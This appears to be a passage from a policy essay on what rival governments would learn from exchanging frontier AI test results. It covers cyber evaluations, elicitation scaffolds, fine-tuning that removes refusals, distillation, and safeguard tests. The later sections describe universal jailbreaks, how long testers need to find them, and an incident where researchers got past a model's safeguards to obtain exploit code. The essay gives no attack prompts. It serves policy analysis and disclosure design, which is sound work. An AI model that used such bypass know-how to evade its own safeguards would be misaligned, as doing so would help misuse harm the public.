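Public evidence leaves plenty of room for such an improvement, because estimates of the American lead depend so much on the choice of test. In October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the lead at a record low of 3%, based on the best scores on one public leaderboard, 83.4 for Anthropic and 81.1 for DeepSeek. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate of up to nine months, and cited a general index on which the best American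 model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47.

### How repeated results reveal pace

A series of dated test results shows how fast a developer is progressing, as well as how capable each model is. UK AISI has such a series from testing models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. An attack on the network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

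In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

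The increase from three to six completions in ten attempts is, by itself, weak evidence that the model improved. If the two versions were equally good, the second would still complete at least three more attempts than the first about 13% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes real improvement more likely. A rival could also learn from the series that Anthropic was still improving the model after announcing it, since UK AISI noted that a later version of the same model can change AISI's view of the frontier.

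The institute's longer series is better evidence of pace. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that is about 16 minutes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

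Even in the longer series, the estimates for long tasks rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. But the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

A rival with a series of scores can extrapolate the trend to models it has never seen. The schedule of an exchange therefore matters as much as the number of results. A government that reports once, when a model comes out, reveals little that its rival could not see anyway, but one that tests models during training and reports every month would reveal how fast its developers are progressing before they release anything.

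The method also works on models from a competitor that shares nothing. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. One of them had finished the attack in six of ten attempts and another in seven. Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

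### When an exchange would add something

None of these evaluations of Chinese models required an agreement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up.

A laboratory in Beijing that tests American models has to use the public versions, and for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 these have filters outside the model that block many hacking requests. A blocked request would count as a failure, so the laboratory would tend to underestimate American models in this field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used versions with the filters off for its capability tests to avoid this problem. Refusal training stayed on for every model, but GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI ran to check its safeguards. Results with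 the filters off would correct Beijing's estimate of the American models.

A rival would learn more from the scores of unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, on an index built from about fifteen cyber tests. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A rival that extrapolated from earlier models would have badly underestimated American models' hacking ability in April, and a single honestly reported score would have corrected the estimate.

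In this case, though, the rival could read the score on a British government website within weeks of the announcement, even though almost no one had access to Mythos Preview itself. Before deciding that cyber scores are too sensitive to exchange, Washington and its allies would have to consider how many they already publish. Only the scores of models that no company has announced would be new to Beijing. Their value declines quickly, because it lies only in seeing them before the developer announces the model and an institute publishes its results.

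### What makes the inference less reliable

The most common problem is saturation, which happens when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of mathematics problems, Opus 4.8 97.1% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the same three scored 41.7%, 60.7% and 80.1%. A rival who saw only the mathematics scores would have judged the three models about equal.

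Cyber tests are also becoming too easy to separate the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of UK AISI's longest tasks every time, so the institute could not tell how much harder a task the model could complete. Epoch found that saturated tests had also hidden Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, which became clear only when researchers released harder ones. UK AISI expects its simulated networks, which have no defenders, to stop separating the strongest models soon too. In chemistry and biology, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had passed its expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and were beating it by up to 60%. On a knowledge test with a maximum score, strong models would soon all score near that maximum, so rivals who exchanged scores would learn little about each other.

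Small samples make capability estimates less precise. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements allowed only a few cyber tests, so the two institutes estimated its overall cyber ability from a single test, the 41-task ExploitBench, and its confidence interval is wider than those of the other models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July, with a margin of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a difference in capability. The scaffold the testers use can change a score by more than that.

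Training aimed at particular skills is harder to correct for, because more testing in the same field does not help. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index when it came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), though it had slipped to ninth by September. The AI news site The Decoder reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. It did not run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result an exploit can achieve, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. An observer who estimated Kimi K3's general capability from its ExploitBench results would have placed it far too low.

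Part of this difference may come from the general index rather than the model. Chinese models have tended to do worse on CAISI's private tests than on public ones, so a third place on a public index may overstate the model's ability. But CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also fell short of older American models in hacking and software work, so the weakness may well be real.

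There is a deeper disagreement about why abilities rise together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores, and a second, much smaller one mostly separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Models high on the second dimension are good at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's priorities. One explanation for the general dimension is that models have a single underlying ability, and improving it improves every skill. The other is that developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all, and scores rise together because developers can pay for all of that work at once.

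A hacking score is a good guide to a rival's whole programme if the first explanation is right, but mostly shows how much the rival has invested in hacking if the second is right. Epoch's author regards the second dimension as slight evidence for the second explanation. Under either explanation, the correlation should hold for most commercial models, because developers today try to improve everything together. It would be much less reliable for a model that a military agency had trained for one job. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still score low on Epoch's general index.

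An observer who has both a model's general score and its score in one field can detect specialisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cyber tests to the institute's data and gives each model a cyber score on the same scale as its general score. A model whose cyber score is well above its general score is unusually good at hacking for its overall strength. Epoch scales both scores to rise at the same average pace, so the comparison can't show whether hacking is improving faster than other abilities, but it can show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models pulling ahead in a field where they used to lag. A government that received only cyber results under an agreement could make this comparison for any released model by measuring the general score itself, but it would have to guess the general score of an unreleased model.

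If a ban on weapons help worked, a rival could infer even less about a model's general capability from its biology score. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact, and the question set that Ren and colleagues used is partly meant to measure how well such removal works. A model that had lost its knowledge of pathogens would score low in biology however strong it was at everything else. The state that shared the score would then have less reason to keep it secret.

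## What elicitation methods, scaffolds and fine-tuning teach a rival

A method stays useful to a competitor longer than a score does, because the competitor can use it on its own models. A score describes one model on one date and is of little use once a newer model comes out. A laboratory in Beijing that learned how the private scaffold in the invented example worked could try to get the same ten-point gain from its own models.

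This is largely why Bucknall and colleagues rank testing among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, even though a checker needs the same details. How much a rival gains depends on what the method adds, whether it works on another developer's model and how soon it goes out of date.

### What a method is worth in months

A better prompt might add ten points to a mathematics score and a web browser five points to a knowledge score, but these gains can't be compared directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C uses an enhancement such as a prompt or tool, and C′ is the estimated training compute a model would need to perform equally well without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. For example,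 if a model with a scaffold matches one without a scaffold that was trained with five times the compute, the scaffold's gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results, without running experiments of their own, and could often set only a lower limit. Most of the methods they studied had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. Any fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

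The unit converts into time. Suppose that a field's effective compute (training compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows g times a year. The field then needs t years to achieve the same improvement through ordinary growth, where

t = ln(gain) / ln(g)

For a gain of 5 and growth of 15 times a year, a rate assumed only for illustration, t = ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 0.6 years, or about seven months. With growth of 10 times a year, t is about eight months, and with growth of 5 times a year it is exactly one year. The table applies the rate of 15 to some of the methods that Davidson and colleagues studied.

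| Method | Gain, on the tests where it helped | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model | Worth at 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times | at least 10 months |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged | at least 13 months |
| A scaffold that splits a task among copies of the model | over 10 | none | about 80 times | at least 10 months |
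| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times | at least 14 months |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged | about 10 months |

Seven months is about the same as the four-to-eight-month lag that CAISI and UK AISI estimated for the best Chinese models, but one shared method would not necessarily close that gap. The gain applies only to tasks where the method helps. A calculator, for example, doesn't improve a model's virology. The rival also gains only what it lacks. If it already has a method worth a factor of 3 and receives one worth a factor of 5, it gains ln(5/3) / ln 15 ≈ 0.19 years, a little over two months. The figures in the table are also dated, because they come from models many generations old and developers have since built several of these methods into their products.

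### Prompts

Prompts are the easiest method to copy because they are only text, but they can go out of date quickly. A rival that learned today to tell its models to think step by step would gain almost nothing, because its reasoning models already do so.

Some prompts stay useful for longer. A tester trying to bring out a model's hacking ability may write down which approach to try first or how to recognise a dead end. This is expert knowledge that would help any model or person who read it. Solved examples also stay useful. Davidson and colleagues found that showing a model a few of them improved its results on one set of language tests as much as increasing its training compute by a factor of more than 26. In a weapons test, the solved examples would themselves be hazardous.

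### Tools and scaffolds

The clearest recent measurement of what a scaffold adds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player must work out by trying moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for OpenAI's newest model at the time. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to a model as it works.

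The standard harness treats every developer's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows long, which developers call compaction. The two headline scores come from different settings for how hard the model thinks. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the second. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, so the harness mattered far more than the amount of thinking. The best run also cost less with OpenAI's features, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without them.

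In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support this finding.

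ARC-AGI-3 doesn't involve weapons, but its lesson probably applies to hacking, because a model breaking into a network over hundreds of steps also has to remember what it has tried. UK AISI used compaction in its long cyber tests for this reason.

A laboratory in Beijing can copy the idea behind OpenAI's settings but not the settings themselves, which are switches in OpenAI's own service. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a scaffold transfers between developers. The scaffold writes every move and its outcome to a log file, which the model can search with code. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, adding the log to an otherwise identical set-up raised the scores of three models, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, by 15.7 to 21.0 points.

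The log also helped a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fox and colleagues let each model play five games in a row of NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent, and averaged its best result. The log raised Kimi K3's score from 5.1% to 11.3% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from 13.5% to 24.5%. Both scores roughly doubled, but the gap grew from 8.4 points to 13.2. A state that shares a scaffold with a weaker rival does help the rival, but if both use it, the stronger model may gain more. This is weak evidence because it comes from one game and two models running on different underlying software.

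The details of a scaffold may matter less than the idea behind it. With GPT-5.5, the simple log used by Fox and colleagues, which has a prompt of about 30 lines, scored 41.2%. One of the strongest competing scaffolds, with a prompt of about 600 lines, helper programs and two assistant agents, scored 45.1% but used 5.8 times as many tokens. When Fox and colleagues limited the model to reading files, their score fell to 23.1%. It recovered to 38.3% once the model could search the log and run Python code. A rival could therefore recreate most of this scaffold from one instruction to keep a full record and let the model search it with code. A government that withheld its software but described how it worked in a test report might give away most of the value.

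Others can easily take up such an idea. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, put the log into their own harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The self-reported score covers 25 games, the same number as the public set, and the official score comes from different games, so the true gain is uncertain.

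Scaffolds also go out of date, sometimes within months. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's better harness to reach 38.3%. By September, Astra scored 62.7% without it, though on a different set of games. A rival that spent the summer copying the July harness would have had a useful tool, but the next model had already surpassed the gain it offered.

### Repeated attempts and computing budget

Giving a model more attempts, or more tokens per attempt, requires no clever engineering, but a rival might learn where the extra compute helps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and five tests outside cyber. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score by anywhere from 6.4 points on a set of hard mathematics problems to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last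 Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

On the expert questions, further attempts added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the answers was right, and a user without the answer key may not know which one to pick.

Hackers can see within minutes whether a break-in worked, but a novice growing cells in a laboratory may wait days for a result. Extra attempts should therefore help an attacker more in cyber than in biology, and knowing how many attempts the testers allowed should also help a rival more in cyber.

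A competitor that sees results for different numbers of attempts can also judge whether failures came from bad luck or lack of skill. In the invented example, the model took over 14 networks with one attempt each and 31 with ten. If it had the same 14% chance at every network on every attempt, it would have taken over about 78 with ten attempts, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. The actual figure is much lower, so the model probably couldn't have taken over most of the remaining networks however often it tried.

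*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate on cyber tasks. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI gave the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. An average run at 50 million tokens in the study cost only around $10.

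UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect by how long tasks take people. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the longest task a model could do with 80% reliability from roughly two hours to 14. At the institute's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that gain of 2.8 doublings would have taken about 13 months of new model releases tested at the smaller budget. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

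This knowledge transfers only to models that can use it. UK AISI found that until late 2025 many models levelled off early, so extra tokens mostly added expense. It also doesn't apply to every task. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, nearly doubling the budget for one set of software problems added 0.3 points, and a far larger increase added about as little on medical questions. The right budget also keeps changing. In April, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens. By June, McFadyen and colleagues had found that a newer version levelled off within that limit.

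A state loses little by telling a rival how many tokens and attempts its testers allowed, because the British government has already published the general lesson. The information may even be less useful to China than to other countries, because American export limits leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips. A method that saves tokens, such as Fox and colleagues' log, should be more useful to them than one that uses more of them.

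### Fine-tuning and OpenAI's worst-case test

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is the most powerful of these methods when it works and the hardest for outsiders to judge. The best public example is gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so testing only the released version would have missed the main danger.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to do what an attacker would do. Working inside OpenAI before the release, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then compared the result with OpenAI's o3 and with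 open-weight models from China.

The fine-tuned model scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

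Training made a large difference in biology, partly because the model no longer refused to answer, but little difference in hacking. Most of the hacking failures were general ones, such as poor use of time or giving up too soon on a promising approach. None of the other elicitation methods that Wallace and colleagues tried for hacking added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

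The study may understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say their training material was limited and their scaffolds simple. They also did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the comparison favors their fine-tuned model.

The study sets a useful precedent for disclosure. Wallace and colleagues described their approach only in outline, because the details could help an attacker, and did not release the fine-tuned model. Readers can see what was tried and how well it worked, but they can't repeat it. A competitor still learns that further training improved results in biology but mostly not in hacking, which could save it an expensive experiment. Thurnherr makes the general point that leaked test results can steer rivals towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. Results from a failed experiment can also steer them away.

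How well fine-tuning transfers to a rival depends on whether the rival obtains the model's weights, the training recipe or the training material. The weights give it the fine-tuned model itself. The recipe works only for a laboratory with similar software and enough computing power, though both countries have such laboratories. The training material is the easiest to reuse because it can improve any developer's models, including future ones.

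Conclusions about how much elicitation helps go out of date faster than the published methods do. In OpenAI's August 2025 study, extra attempts and better scaffolds barely helped gpt-oss with hacking. Within a few months, UK AISI found that newer models gained a lot from bigger budgets. A rival that concluded from the OpenAI study that elicitation in hacking was a waste of effort would have been wrong by the end of the year.

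### A test as a training target

Developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. This requires many tasks and an automatic way to tell success from failure, and a good weapons-uplift test supplies both.

OpenAI's study illustrates that tests can also serve as training material. Wallace and colleagues took the hacking challenges OpenAI used to test its models, trained on the easier sets and kept the hardest for the final evaluation. If the United States handed over its 100 simulated networks, a laboratory in Beijing could do the same, running its model on them thousands of times and rewarding each takeover. Davidson and colleagues describe a version of this for programming, in which a model writes its own puzzles, a computer checks the solutions and the developer trains the model on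 the correct ones. This method used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training.

Sharing a test in this way might make the rival's model better at hacking in general. It might also make the model good at attacking those particular networks and little else, in which case the test would no longer measure hacking ability and neither state could use it as evidence.

The danger is smaller in hacking than in biology, because public hacking competitions already supply plenty of challenges with automatic checks. OpenAI took its own challenges from them. Biology tests need expert judgement, which is scarce. For one of its tests, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures they had used that were not available online, then to devise questions about what might go wrong. This produced 52 procedures with three questions each, a set that a competitor could not download.

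### What a rival can get without an exchange

Much of this is already public. The log scaffold, OpenAI's two settings and UK AISI's findings on budgets were all published in 2026, and the public framework Inspect includes compaction. Chinese developers also do their own elicitation work, such as finding the settings that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2.

They may also be taking the results of American elicitation directly, through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no access to the stronger model's weights. The last row of the table above is a form of distillation, and Davidson and colleagues put its gain at about 10 for 2.5% of the training cost. The copying model picks up whatever habits make the stronger model's answers good, including those that began as elicitation methods and were later trained into the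 stronger model.

American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, had used tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to avoid detection (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). In September, American law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and SpaceX, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). Anthropic says it has disrupted attempts by seven Chinese laboratories since February (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*).

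China rejects the accusations. Its foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and asked Washington to stop "smearing China". Beijing has also said that distillation is common across the industry, which is true, but the dispute is about unauthorised copying. The accusers are a government that wants to keep its lead and companies that compete with the accused, so their figures deserve some caution.

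If the accusations of distillation are even half right, a few hundred test transcripts from a released model would add little to what Chinese developers already collect. The argument is much weaker for unreleased models, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't access, and Anthropic says the attempts on Claude targeted its generally available models. Distillation also captures only the answers a model gives with its safeguards on. The filters and refusals on American models block much of the weapons-related help that a safeguards-off test is designed to elicit, so transcripts from such a test would contain material that distillation misses.

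The value of a private scaffold is harder to estimate. Fox and colleagues found that a simple public scaffold scored within a few points of elaborate ones, but they compared it only with other published scaffolds. A laboratory's best in-house hacking scaffold could be much further ahead, and a rival could not tell without seeing scores with and without that scaffold.

Sharing token budgets, numbers of attempts and general testing practice helps a competitor least. It would gain most from expert-written tasks, automatic graders, weapons-specific training material and transcripts from models with their safeguards off, because it cannot get these from a published paper or a public chatbot, and they would also help with every later model it builds.

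## What safeguard tests reveal about ways to misuse a model

The results of safeguard tests can help a rival misuse the other side's models, whereas elicitation methods help it improve its own. Testers act as attackers and try to get help that the model should refuse to give. Some reports cover both these tests and the model's ability.

### What safeguard tests measure

The usual measure is how long testers need to find a general weakness (security researchers call it a universal jailbreak), meaning one way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of forbidden request. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute found such a weakness in every system it tested. In biology, however, the expert effort needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests at the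 institute, gave these times:

| What Davies compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful topics and on biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| The latest models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies calls time a rough measure and attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, since more capable models were only slightly harder to trick. Seven hours may deter an amateur, but it is very little time for an intelligence agency. The figures may also soon be out of date, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way to find general weaknesses in the best-defended systems.

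Testers without inside help also get past safeguards. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Investigators met some resistance from all four, such as refusals and account suspensions, but got usable help with planning an attack from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

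A report may also give the number of weaknesses the testers found, which is harder to interpret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of general weaknesses in two of four leading models. A high count could mean a weak model or thorough testers. Comparing the findings of two independent teams would give a better idea of how many weaknesses remain. If each team finds ten and eight are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. Both estimates are probably too low, because the teams will tend to find the same easily found weaknesses.

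A report may compare a model's scores with safeguards on and off. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 60 of 100 forbidden questions with its safeguards off, 2 with them on, and 55 with them on once testers have found a general weakness. These scores show the model's ability, but also that the safeguards stop ordinary users and that exploiting the weakness restores 53 of the 58 lost answers. Testers often count only whether the model complied, and UK AISI warns that this doesn't show whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

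The material the testers work from is much more sensitive than any of these numbers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers unprotected versions of its models, the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. A rival with that material could look for weaknesses the testers had missed.

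### Who gains from a disclosed weakness

How useful a weakness is depends on what the recipient can already do. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 grades a weakness by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could obtain it. A weakness that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating without being graded on the other factors.

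Among governments, a state with weaker models has the most to gain from bypassing a rival's safeguards, because it can use a stronger model without having to build one. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was made generally available with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. A general weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore give anyone with an account some of the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for those partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that nobody had found one by the end of June. A state that exploited such a weakness would have to send its requests to an American company, which could notice them, close the accounts and learn what the state was trying to do.

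Criminals and terrorists start with less, so a leak would help them more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to bypass safeguards and get help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have done the same for hacking. Each government office that receives the details of a weakness is another place they could leak from. Even after a leak, a model's answers don't automatically become a working weapon, as the trial with 153 novices showed.

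A weakness in one model may also exist in others, which complicates an exchange of test results. An American report on an American model could show Beijing how to get past the safeguards on several companies' models, and possibly how to fix the same weakness in a Chinese one. A Chinese report could help Washington in the same ways.

A state gains little from getting past a rival model's safeguards if its own models are as strong, because it can run them with the safeguards off. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained help with software vulnerabilities, including code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, getting past the safeguards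 would give Beijing no help that it couldn't already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken with the technical staff involved, also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Safeguard tests reveal little new about how to misuse open-weight models, because users can already remove the safeguards themselves. Developers can make misuse harder by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested that approach on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though its effects may not survive fine-tuning. Because so many leading Chinese models are open-weight, the United States would give away more than China in an exchange of safeguard details, as it would in an exchange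 of safeguards-off results.

### How developers and testers handle disclosure now

When government institutes find a weakness before a release, they tell the developer, which fixes it before anyone publishes an account of it. Anthropic describes repairing several weaknesses this way. It redesigned its safeguards in response to one of them, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards that led to fixes, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Within one business day, OpenAI also fixed two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

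Published accounts then leave out the details. GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and its detailed findings don't say which platform gave which answers.

Independent researchers have a harder time reporting flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting ways past their safeguards. For chemical, biological and nuclear topics, both companies require a confidentiality agreement, which can prevent a researcher from warning another company with the same problem. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a general weakness to Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that its model had given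 instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both writers have a professional stake in better reporting channels.

As a remedy, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed something similar for dangerous model abilities, based on interviews with 66 experts and on how the software industry handles security flaws. "Finders", such as developers and outside testers, would report to a "coordinator", preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", such as the agencies and companies that protect power grids or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders would then have as much time as possible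 to prepare before the public found out.

Parts of this now exist:

- **A clearinghouse, for a different problem.** ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a June order that set one up for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched "Gold Eagle" in July to share and patch flaws that AI discovers, as Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported. Its subject is flaws in ordinary software, while a safeguard weakness is a flaw in the AI model. Experts also told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had overstated what it could do.
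- **A common language for severity.** O'Brien and colleagues suggested the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as one possible author. In November 2026 it published a draft that grades a weakness from zero to three on four measures, Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports. The draft concerns hacking, is open for comment until 21 December, and comes with a warning not to rely on it yet.
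- **Reporting routes.** In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, the centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Whether it works will depend on developers' cooperation.
- **Voluntary promises.** After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant weaknesses and let it test the repairs.

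None of these arrangements includes a rival government. O'Brien and colleagues do suggest warning other governments, but their examples are intelligence allies, individual countries and the Australia Group, an export-control forum. They want to limit awareness of a dangerous ability to those who need it.

### When a weakness cannot be fully repaired

Repairing an AI model is less certain to remove a weakness than patching software, where a patch usually removes the flaw. Fixing a weakness before sharing it therefore works less well for rival AI companies. A company that runs its own model can repair it for all users at once, without waiting for them to install an update, but Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

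The Amazon report led the US government to put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. To fix the weakness, it then trained a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

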